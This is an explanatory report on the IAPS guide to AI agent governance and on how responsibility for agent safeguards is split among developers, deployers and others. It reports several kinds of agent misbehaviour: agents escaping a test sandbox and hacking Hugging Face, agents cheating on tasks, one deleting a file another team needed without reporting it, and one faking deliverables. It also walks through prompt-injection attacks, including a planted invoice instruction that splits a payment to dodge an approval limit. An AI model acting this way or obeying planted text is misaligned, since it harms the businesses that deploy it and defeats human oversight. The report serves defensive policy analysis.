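# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on who should be responsible for AI agent safeguards

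## What is the IAPS guide, and why does it ask who should safeguard agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals in the world with little or no explicit instruction on how to do it. A chatbot asked for a flight to Lisbon lists some options, while an agent picks one, fills in the form and pays. Different organisations may have trained the underlying model, built the agent, offered it to the public and taken the payment. Each can do only part of the work of preventing the agent from causing harm, and how to divide that work among them is a new question in AI policy.

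The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research nonprofit in the United States, touched on who should safeguard AI agents in *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide by Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz. IAPS published the guide on 17 April 2025, and a preprint followed on 27 May. Because the guide introduces the whole field, its remarks on who should act are scattered. It sorts proposed safeguards into five groups and says, often tentatively, who is in a position to apply them. IAPS took the subject further in its 2026 papers.

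### The institute and its method

IAPS's launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, describes the institute's mission as reducing risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI. Its first three research teams worked on AI regulation, the governance of computing power, and international governance and China, and the institute took up agents later. According to the biographies on its site, Jam Kraprayoon works on agent governance in the Frontier Security team, which Zoe Williams led before she became managing director. Rida Fayyaz has an engineering background, a master's degree in public policy and seven years of project management experience at Tesla and Apple.

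According to IAPS's *Governance* page, its fiscal sponsor is Rethink Priorities, a California nonprofit that runs the institute's operations and whose board holds the institute to account. IAPS comments on the duties of AI companies but takes no funding from them or any other for-profit organisation. At least one large backer, Open Philanthropy, shares its premise that advanced AI carries serious risks. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898 for IAPS's salaries and other running costs, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

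IAPS reviewed the literature and interviewed experts for the guide, but ran no experiments of its own. It gathered measures that other researchers had proposed, many of them inspired by finance and autonomous vehicles, and wrote short fictional scenes to show how some might work. It acknowledges that most of these measures were untested and that only a small number of people were working on them. Its views on who should do what are therefore informed judgement, and it hedges them with "likely" and "might".

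### How a model becomes an agent

Current agents are built around a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. On its own, the model takes in text or images and returns an output, but it cannot take actions such as buying a ticket. Scaffolding, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and planning.

In a simple design, the scaffolding sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a next step, such as searching for flights on a given date. The scaffolding carries out the search, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model indicates that the job is finished or the scaffolding stops it. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffolding may keep older information in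 a database and fetch it when needed. It may also prompt the model to break a large goal into smaller ones, or to criticise its own plan before going on. In some designs, several agents divide the work and check each other.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the same architecture and, like IAPS, say that agency comes in degrees. IAPS looks at how complex a system's goals and surroundings are, how directly it affects the world and how well it adapts to surprises. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They conclude that an agent that follows a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that chooses its own steps may need much more. A rule that treated both the same would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

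Scaffolding can also change how capable an agent is. IAPS cites Palisade Research, which scored 95% on a popular hacking benchmark, far above earlier work, by improving the prompts and the use of tools. This makes it harder to argue that the company that trains the model should bear all the responsibility, because its tests before release may not reveal what the model can do with someone else's software.

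### Who holds which part of the control

Suppose a travel agency puts a booking agent on its website. The *model developer* is the organisation that trained the foundation model. The *agent builder*, here a small software firm, wrote the scaffolding and assembled the agent. The travel agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that offers an agent to users or uses it in its own operations. The airline's reservation system and the card processor are *service providers*, which supply tools or infrastructure that agents use. The customer who makes the request is the *user*.

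IAPS defines only one of these terms outright, "service provider", and uses "developer" both for the organisation that trains a model and for the one that builds an agent around it. The difference is easy to miss because one company often does both. OpenAI, for example, trained the model behind Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and also built and released the agent. But AutoGPT and BabyAGI, open-source projects from 2023, were scaffolding built around existing language models, and Salesforce sells businesses a platform for building and deploying their own agents.

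Suppose the booking agent buys forty tickets when the customer wanted four. The model developer shaped the model's general behavior, including how readily it asks about an odd request, but did not set this travel agency's rules. The agent builder decided whether the agent could pay without a confirmation step. The travel agency could have capped the number of tickets, and it can normally see the agent's inputs and outputs. The card processor sees little more than a payment request, but it can refuse the payment. The customer might have caught the error if someone had shown it to them in time.

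The guide uses the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. A model may be able to plan a purchase, for example, but it can't complete one until somebody gives it a card number. IAPS therefore places technical safeguards at three layers: the model, the system built around it, and the wider ecosystem of payment services, browsers and other agents. A payment company has no access to the model layer, where training applies, but it has a great deal of power in the ecosystem.

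A party that can act may not want to. The travel agency may dislike a confirmation page that reduces its sales, and the card processor earns a fee on all forty tickets. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz note that the parties have "different opportunities and incentives to intervene", and they call for a better understanding of who could lead or support each effort. They list developers, service providers, users, regulators and, more speculatively, future AI agents.

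The guide opens with two imagined futures, one of which shows what could happen when control over agents is poorly divided. In it, agents that were assigned to corporate maintenance years earlier still run thousands of shell companies without their developers' oversight, and they start buying abandoned strip malls. Elsewhere in the story, well-meaning deployers discover that their agents are doing harm and often cannot shut them down. The story is fiction, but it is plausible that people would set agents running without anyone keeping the ability to stop them.

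### Why agents need separate treatment

IAPS argues that agents need separate attention, even though other software also has many suppliers and much of AI policy already covers chatbots. Its first reason is that agents act through outside tools. A sufficiently capable agent could find a weakness in a computer system, break in and remove data, whereas a chatbot might only explain how to carry out such an attack. This dependence on tools also gives defenders more places to intervene, since each tool has an owner who can restrict it. But training alone is a weaker safeguard when models use tools. The guide cites evidence that models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation refuse less reliably when they run as browser agents.

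When agents also interact with each other, good behaviour by each one may not be enough. In 2025 work that IAPS cites, Hammond and colleagues simulated two self-driving cars that both aimed to drive safely but followed different conventions for yielding, one American and one Indian. The cars crashed in 77.5% of runs. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a computer worm that consists of a hidden text instruction. An AI email assistant that reads the instruction passes it on to the next assistant. If the two assistants belong to different deployers, neither deployer controls the whole chain.

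Users may also not know how an agent did a task, or whether it did it at all, because people delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch them. A user can see a chatbot's answer on the screen, but an agent may take dozens of steps in a few seconds and leave only the result. IAPS adds, with less evidence, that agents might help supervise other agents, which chatbots could hardly do.

The guide sorts the dangers into four kinds:

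- Malicious use: people may employ agents to spread disinformation, automate cyberattacks or pursue dangerous biology with less skill and at lower cost.
- Accidents and loss of control: failures range from ordinary mistakes to agents that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
- Security risks: attackers may hijack an agent through its tools, its stored memory or the other agents it deals with.
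- Other systemic risks: mass deployment may put people out of work, concentrate power in few hands or unsettle markets.

IAPS acknowledges that the evidence for these risks is uneven. Researchers had already tricked agents into helping with cybercrime, but loss of control seemed unlikely given what agents could do at the time, and some experts thought it implausible altogether.

### What agents could do then, and what they can do now

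Those abilities were modest, according to benchmark results the guide compiled in December 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that agents roughly matched people on tasks of about thirty minutes but completed under 20% of tasks that take a person an hour or more. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the best agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 14.41% of the time, compared with 78.24% for humans. On a set of real software problems, the success rate fell from 20.8% to 4.8% for problems that would take a person one to four hours, and to zero for longer ones.

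IAPS did not expect this to last. It cited a finding that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. It also noted that companies were deploying agents anyway. The payments firm Klarna, for example, said its AI assistants did the work of about 700 full-time customer service staff. But by the end of the year, IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* described "mixed delivery" on the promised year of the agent. Software engineering had gone far towards automation, but agents that operate a computer as a person would were still struggling.

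*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a harder test published that autumn, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals had already done most of them for pay, and the median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An agent receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects.

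By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The agent scored this high partly because of scaffolding. The evaluators had added a second agent that played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. In November, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the newer Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

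| Date of result | Best score on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

WebArena and the Remote Labor Index test different kinds of work, so their scores don't form a single trend. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require dealing with a client, and the index doesn't measure harm or how an agent behaves when attacked. But an agent can now deliver acceptable work on two in five of the index's projects, many of which would take a professional more than a day. That removes one reason to put off preparing. When IAPS called society "largely unprepared" for capable agents in April 2025, a sceptic could fairly reply that agents failed at most hour-long tasks, which left plenty of time to prepare.

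The three in five that fail also make the question of who should act more pressing. Agents in late 2026 succeed often enough to be given serious work but fail often enough to need checking, and their failures can be hard to see. 新智元 reports that in the July round, an agent built on GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could tell. Automated judges overrated that agent's work nearly threefold. Somebody with the right software and enough time has to check the work, and at the travel agency or the design studio it is far from obvious whether the model developer, the agent builder, the deployer or the customer should do it.

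## Which safeguards does the guide give to developers, deployers and others?

IAPS sorts agent safeguards into five groups by their intended result, such as letting people stop an agent or trace its actions. Its remarks on four of the groups together give a rough division of labour, but it doesn't say who should apply the safeguards in the other group.

### Three layers and five groups

The three layers for technical measures (model, system and ecosystem) come from Toner and colleagues (2024), and the same rule can often be applied at any of them. For example, to stop an agent from ever sending money to a stranger, a model developer can train the model to refuse, an agent builder can write a payment tool that accepts only listed accounts, and a bank can hold the transfer. Training only makes refusal likely, and a clever prompt may overcome it. The payment tool cannot accept an unlisted account,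 whatever the model outputs, and the bank's hold works even if an attacker controls the agent's software.

IAPS includes policy and legal measures as well as technical ones. Its examples are a law that gives every agent a unique ID and guidance that agents should not make payments above some limit without human sign-off.

| Group | Aim | Two examples | Who acts, according to the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
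| Alignment | The agent behaves as the person or organisation it works for would want | Matching the agent's attitude to risk to the user's; alignment tests | Most likely the developer |
| Control | The agent stays within hard limits | Shutdown mechanisms; rollback of actions | Perhaps mainly deployers, with service providers; users for some approvals |
| Visibility | People can see what the agent does and can do | Agent IDs; activity logs | Developers, deployers and service providers, each for what they can see |
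| Security and robustness | The agent withstands attacks and surprises | Access controls; sandboxes | Nobody named |
| Societal integration | Law and institutions adapt to agents | Liability rules; agents that follow the law by design | No single actor: laws, standards and industry practice |

Alignment falls to the developer because the main method works during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and those ratings produce a reward signal used to train the model. But some of the guide's alignment measures can be added after training, so the agent builder has more alignment work than the guide suggests. In one of the guide's fictional scenes, a financial agent called FinanceBuddy gives a new customer a questionnaire about risk, then avoids volatile shares because his answers were cautious. Whoever built FinanceBuddy could add that questionnaire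 to a model from any company. Another measure, which can also run in the scaffolding, uses a second model to paraphrase the agent's written reasoning and remove hidden messages.

The guide says responsibility for control "might fall primarily on the deployers", who have to build the limits into the environment where the agent works. Service providers can cut off access to their own infrastructure, and users share responsibility when the agent has to ask a person before continuing. A shutdown mechanism can stop an agent immediately or let it wind down in an orderly way. A timeout stops it after a set period or number of actions. Rollback depends on the service provider, since a deployer can ask for a payment back but only the bank or card company can void it.

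The guide's example of shutdown is less convincing than the idea itself. A content moderation agent called Sentinel pauses itself when it detects that it is flagging far more posts than usual without matching complaints from users. That deals with an ordinary malfunction, but an attacker who had taken over Sentinel could presumably disable the self-check too, so the forum's owner would want separate software to count the posts Sentinel flags.

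Developers, deployers and service providers have different visibility into an agent. Developers can test its abilities before release. Deployers can by default see all of its inputs and outputs, although privacy law or company policy may limit this, and a service provider sees the requests that reach its own tools. All of them could use an agent ID, which IAPS took up again in its 2026 policy proposals, to learn what an agent is for, who developed it and which incidents it has caused. Investigators could use activity logs to reconstruct what happened. More visibility can mean less privacy, and IAPS suggests that the detail in a log should depend on how risky the agent's work is.

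Security and robustness is the group of safeguards that IAPS doesn't assign to anyone. IAPS describes a fictional agent called Zer0 that finds unknown flaws in software. Vetted defenders get it first, a wider circle of researchers gets it later, and the public gets only a reduced version, but IAPS doesn't say who runs this scheme. It also doesn't say who builds sandboxes, which are closed environments that check whatever crosses their boundary. A reasonable guess is that the agent builder or deployer sets up the sandbox, the organisation that offers the agent decides who gets access, and the model developer tests the model against attacks.

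Societal integration is mostly work for legislators, courts and standards bodies, because technical measures don't settle who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Gaps in the division

IAPS leaves deployers out of its list of stakeholders who could lead or support agent governance, even though it gives them the largest part in control. It may have counted them among the users. The omission matters because the guide's readers include organisations that run agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, lists the guide as reputable guidance for such organisations. A company reading the guide would learn that it is probably responsible for control, but would not find a list of its duties.

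The guide also uses "developer" in two senses, which can leave responsibility unclear. In a scene about an advertising agent called AdGent, the developer is the firm that made the agent and failed to test where the agent placed advertisements. If that firm had bought the model from another company, it would be unclear from the guide which of the two should have run the test.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also blurs the roles when it compares the toolkits that programmers use to build agents. OpenAI's toolkit comes with checks on inputs and outputs and a way to trace the agent's steps, but "the deployer" must add enforcement for individual actions. Anthropic's has a permission system, but the deployer must add a record of where data came from. Both additions are programming work. At the travel agency, the small software firm that built the booking agent would have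 had to do this work, and the agency might never have heard of it.

The guide also covers who can act in much more detail than who must. It predicts that a developer is "most likely to be involved" in alignment and notes that a service provider is in a position to restrict access, but neither statement creates a duty. When several parties could have prevented a loss and none of them had to, each can reasonably say that it expected another to do it.

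### A bill split to fit under the limit

A hypothetical case, not taken from the guide, illustrates this division of safeguards. A furniture maker pays its suppliers using an agent that a software firm built on another company's model. Any payment above $5,000 needs sign-off from an accounts clerk. An attacker emails an invoice for $9,800. In small print, the attacker tells the agent that the finance manager has approved the bill and that it should be paid in two instalments of $4,900. The agent makes both payments within a minute, and the clerk never receives a request.

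The model developer could have trained the model to treat text inside an invoice as information, never as instructions, and to be wary of bills split to fit under a limit. But the developer could not have known that this supplier was fake or that the manager had approved nothing.

The agent builder could have put the limit into code, but the code has to count the right thing:

- A check on each payment lets both through, because $4,900 is below $5,000.
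- A check on the running total for each supplier passes the first payment and stops the second, which would bring the total to $9,800. The company loses half as much.
- A check on the total of the invoice stops both, provided that ordinary software ties each payment to its invoice and doesn't leave this to the agent.

The furniture maker chose the rule and could have chosen a better one. If the agent could pay only suppliers on a list that a person maintains, a payment to a new account would have failed, whatever the amount. Anthropic (2026) says in a filing to the US standards agency NIST that an agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay every possible recipient. The list would not have helped if the attacker had first tricked the clerk into adding the account.

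The bank could have held the second of two equal payments to a new account, or reversed both if the company had reported the fraud in time. But it never saw the invoice, and many honest customers pay in instalments. The clerk couldn't have stopped either payment because the agent never asked the clerk. A regulator could only have acted earlier, for example by requiring limits on total payments.

The guide's division of responsibility works fairly well here. The most dependable fixes are control measures, which are the deployer's responsibility, as IAPS suggests, although the deployer needs the agent builder to write them. The division is weakest on instructions hidden in the small print, because these are a security problem and the guide names nobody as responsible for security safeguards.

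### Why enforcement outside the model has support

IAPS already doubted in 2025 that training would be enough. It cited Kumar and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that browser agents refuse less reliably than chatbots. Attacks that talk a model out of its refusals, or alter its internals to remove them, also seemed to succeed more often against agents. The models tested are now more than two years old, so these findings don't show how agents behave in late 2026.

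However, the underlying problem remains. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) concludes that no amount of training fully protects an agent against notes like the small print on the invoice, which are slipped in while the agent works and appear to show a manager authorising a breach.

Many organisations told NIST something similar in March 2026, after it asked how to secure agents. Wallsten and Lam (2026) summarise more than 80 substantive comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. They report a consensus that the greatest threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They say the AI search company Perplexity, the software firms Elastic and CrowdStrike, and the Frontier Model Forum all want at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. A deterministic layer is ordinary code that gives the same answer every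 time, like the check on the invoice total. Two think tanks cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit with AI companies as members, takes a milder position in its own filing than the one in the summary. It calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness, but it wants model developers to keep part of the job of defending against it. The Forum asks for deterministic controls in combination with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", and it lists fine-tuning among the measures that developers are already working on.

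Anthropic divides an agent system into more parts than IAPS does: the model, its tools, the harness (its word for scaffolding) and the environment in which the agent runs. It argues that the last two determine how much damage a failure does. A model fooled by a hidden instruction can do little harm inside a tight sandbox, but great harm if it has broad access to files and a store of passwords. Anthropic therefore advises deployers to ask how far the damage could spread, as well as whether an attacker can fool the model.

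These filers have a commercial interest in what they argue. Anthropic sells models, and its argument shifts work to the people who use them. CrowdStrike and Elastic sell security software that would sit outside the model. Still, the invoice case supports their argument, because a check on the total stops the fraud whether or not the model detects it.

Outer layers can fail too. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on cheating by agents from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, mentions the case. A sandbox that can contain a weak model may fail when a stronger one tries to escape.

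### How much still depends on the model

Some models need an outer layer of safeguards to catch them far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

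OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and, according to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Gray Swan puts Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Two deployers with the same scaffolding and rules could therefore face very different amounts of misconduct because they picked different models. A model that rarely cheats might still fall for a forged invoice, which Gray Swan's cheating test does not measure.

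Much of the difference in models' tendency to cheat seems to come from their developers' choices. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. CyberScoop reports that the institute's researchers saw no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and that they suspect training and alignment techniques are the cause. If they are right, a deployer cannot solve the problem by buying the most capable model. Questioning the agent afterwards is also a poor check, because fewer than half of the models said breaking the rules was wrong when users challenged them about it.

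However, a model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often in other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the share rose to 94% when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

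The agent builder or the deployer normally sets up a team of agents, and so decides what each agent can see of the others' work. A deployer could, for example, keep rejected work out of the shared record, which the model developer can't do for it. The deployer also chooses the model, and *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* argues that this choice is a governance decision as well as one about cost and performance.

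### What users can catch

The guide leaves "some controls" to users, but products on the market leave them a great deal. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026. In 16, users can set the agent's scope, such as the folders it may open; in 15, the agent asks for approval as it works; and in 14, users can write policies for it. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request.

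Each of the three common methods has its own weakness. One request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and people start to approve them without reading. Many then choose "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions, and only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow them again. Written policies are often plain-language instructions that the model must interpret and obey, so an attacker who can fool the model can also get round the policy.

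The furniture maker would run into this if it responded to the fraud by lowering its limit to $1,000. Both payments of $4,900 would reach the clerk, but so would many legitimate bills, and after a few weeks the clerk might approve all of them out of habit. Wallsten and Lam report that several of the companies that wrote to NIST would match human oversight to the stakes, so that people see fewer but more important requests. That saves attention, but the attacker avoided review by keeping each payment below a fixed threshold.

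Wang and colleagues take the spread of these methods as evidence that human participation works better than any automatic substitute. Their data don't support that conclusion, because they counted features in public documentation, which may leave out automatic checks that companies keep private, and they did not study users. An approval prompt also takes little work for the company that builds the agent, because someone else has to do the checking. Their stronger argument is that only the user knows some facts, such as whether the furniture maker really ordered the timber, which no model can work out from an invoice.

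Anthropic also warns of "consent fatigue" and would rely more on other checks. The agent can present a plan for approval before it starts, flag irreversible steps, or ask when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. These checks give the user fewer and better questions, but they depend on the model again, and a model that accepted the small print would have had no reason to ask.

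### Models that anyone can retrain

IAPS qualifies the developer's role in alignment for open models, which anyone can download. Users can change such a model's alignment by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. The original developer cannot inspect or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's machine. Anyone who retrains the model, intentionally or not, takes over part of the developer's job.

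This matters in practice to deployers, because tests of frontier models now include open models alongside closed ones. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test. The two worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, were closed, so openness alone does not explain the result. A company that adopts an open model can try to improve its behaviour by training it further, which is harder with a closed model. It then has to test the model again, because a published score applies to the version the developer released.

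Controls outside the model still work after the model is retrained. The furniture maker's list of approved suppliers works the same way with an open model, a closed one or one that somebody has tampered with. The list offers no protection when the attacker runs the agent, because the attacker can remove the refusals from an open model and write the scaffolding too. The attacker then controls both the model and system layers, and only the banks, websites and other service providers in the ecosystem can still refuse the agent's requests.

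## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

The attacker has vanished, so the furniture maker could try to recover its $9,800 from the software firm that wrote the payment check, the company that trained the model or the bank. Liability rules settle such claims. They also give companies a reason to prevent failures they expect to pay for. IAPS places liability among its measures for societal integration.

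### Why fault is hard to trace

Product liability law works best when an injury can be clearly traced through a product's use to its design. If a faulty switch in a kettle starts a fire, an engineer can test the switch. An agent may make hundreds of connected decisions over days or weeks, each depending on what earlier steps, websites and tools returned. The invoice fraud took less than a minute, yet the model's training, the check on single payments and the furniture maker's rule all contributed to it. Over a longer task, IAPS expects it to be much harder to divide responsibility among the developer's design choices, the operator's oversight and behaviour that nobody designed.

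Courts also ask whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Drawing on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, IAPS notes that this test may not suit an agent that acts against the intentions of both its user and its developer. The outcome depends heavily on how narrowly a court describes the harm. Anyone who builds payment agents in 2026 can predict that attackers will hide instructions in invoices, even though nobody could have predicted two payments of $4,900 to this particular fake supplier. Each published warning about such attacks makes it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

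Agents are also harder to deter than people. Drivers slow down partly because they could lose money or their licence if they crash, but an agent has no savings to lose and cannot go to prison. Citing Weil (2024), IAPS says agents may therefore be more inclined to take risky actions. The threat of liability has to deter the people who build and run the agent. IAPS also mentions a proposal to train agents to follow the law, because an agent that serves only its user might try to get around it. Model developers would then do some of the work of legal compliance.

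Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz write that the challenges AI already poses for product liability intensify with agents but remain "conceptually similar". They do not conclude that agents need a new theory of liability. This seems right, since courts have long divided blame among carmakers, garages and drivers. It is harder to find out what happened when an agent is involved, so better records may help as much as new legal doctrine.

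### An airline and an advertising agent

The guide describes one real case and one hypothetical case, and a different party pays in each. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could pay full price for his flights and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages.

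The ruling implies that an organisation is responsible for what its system tells the public, whoever built the system. The chatbot only gave information and the customer bought the tickets himself, so the case did not involve an agent in IAPS's sense. But it would be odd for the airline to owe him less if its software had also bought the tickets.

In the invented case, a marketing firm uses an agent called AdGent to promote a financial product. AdGent optimizes for engagement and places the advertisements on websites with extremist content, which damages the financial company's reputation. Investigators find that the marketing firm gave proper guidelines and that the financial company approved only the general strategy. AdGent's developer had not tested the agent enough, so the developer bears primary responsibility and compensates the financial company. The case implies that the careless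 party pays, even if it did not intend the harm.

A legal system could use both rules. Air Canada's customer was an outsider with no way of knowing who had built the chatbot, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline could recover its money from a supplier. The AdGent dispute is between businesses that chose to work together. The customer who received forty tickets could likewise claim from the travel agency, which could then claim from the software firm that left out the confirmation step.

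The AdGent story is not evidence that this would work, because IAPS assumes that a "well-defined liability process" already exists. In the story, investigators can examine all three companies, find a single flaw, and know how much testing would have been enough. In practice, those would be the hardest parts. If the marketing firm had told AdGent to avoid "unsuitable" sites without saying which ones, or if the flaw had come from an update to another company's model, several parties would have had a plausible defence.

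### What the guide leaves open

Few people were working on the guide's largely untested measures, and there was little academic literature either. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) searched for work published between 2020 and 2025 and got more than 3,000 results. After they removed off-topic and non-peer-reviewed work, 21 papers remained, most of which offer concepts or legal analysis. These criteria would exclude a think-tank report like the guide, so the count understates how much people had written, but the results suggest that few had tested anything.

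The conflict between visibility and privacy also affects liability, because the logs needed to prove who was at fault may contain a customer's messages and bank details. IAPS recommends developing a liability regime but leaves open how to divide liability among those who design, deploy and use agents. Governments and companies have since given partial answers.

### Singapore's answer: the deployer

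Under Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable for the agents' actions". The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the framework in January and revised it in May. Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework devoted to agents. The revised version divides the value chain into model developers, platform providers, system providers, tooling providers, deployers and end users. The small software firm behind the booking agent would be a system provider, which removes the ambiguity in IAPS's term "developer".

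IMDA expects deployers to settle much of the rest by contract. It says they should clarify who handles security, what performance the supplier guarantees and how it protects data. They should also ask for technical features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If the supplier cannot provide these, the deployer should build them itself or give the agent a more limited job, such as one without access to sensitive data. Similarly, the drug company MSD already confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system by default.

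The deployer also has to assign responsibility to particular people on its staff. PwC Singapore, which uses a group of agents to draft reports, makes a "use case owner" accountable for responsible use. A technical team maintains the guardrails, and the staff who use a draft must check it first. Perhaps nobody at the furniture maker had the job of asking whether the $5,000 limit applied to payments or to invoices.

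Singapore's framework is guidance, so calling the deployer "accountable" does not mean that a court would make it pay. But Wallsten and Lam expect that a published NIST standard would become a benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases, and that insurers and federal buyers would adopt it too. Courts could use Singapore's framework in the same way. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments, so a company that let its agent pay strangers without that approval would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

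### The EU's answer: separate duties for each role

The European Union's AI Act makes some duties binding. Under the Act, a "provider" is roughly an organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model provider has duties for the model. If the agent counts as a high-risk system, its provider and deployer each have their own duties.

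Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that deployers take on a provider's duties if they rebrand another company's system, substantially modify it or repurpose it for a high-risk use. An employer that bought a general office agent and set it to rank job applicants would probably take on those duties.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. EU and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, companies have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But the EU has moved the deadline for most high-risk uses listed in the Act to 2 December 2027, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October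 2026).

The Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission has confirmed that it covers agents, according to a note by the law firm ECIJA with a garbled English title, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). In its own answer, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in classing it as a systemic risk. Providers of models in that class must consider agentic use when they manage risks. The Commission calls these views "only preliminary".

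The furniture maker would get little help from the Act. Paying suppliers does not look like one of the listed high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, so the duties on the company and its software firm might be light. The Act also deals mainly with compliance, which regulators enforce, and leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, but it provides compensation for individuals, not for businesses like the furniture maker.

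### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an outsider's influence. The telecoms company Ericsson had already called agents "new insiders" in its filing to NIST, according to Wallsten and Lam. An employer limits what a new bookkeeper can sign, keeps records of her work and can suspend her. With an agent, the company that gives it access, usually the deployer, is responsible for these controls.

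Comparing an agent to an employee is useful for security but incomplete as a guide to liability. A bookkeeper knows her employer can sue her if she steals, but nobody can sue a model. An agent also has a supplier, who may be the only one able to repair it. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and extract confidential data without any action by the user. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point to scaffolding that failed to filter the malicious input or block the harmful output. Customers could have restricted what Copilot could read, but Microsoft had to fix the scaffolding.

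### Duties on developers or on deployers?

The best argument for putting duties on developers is that one change in training reaches every customer. Otherwise, thousands of deployers would each have to discover the same flaw and work around it, often without the means to find its cause. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that even OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. Developers also decide how much to test before release, and they would have less reason to look for failures if they were never held responsible for them.

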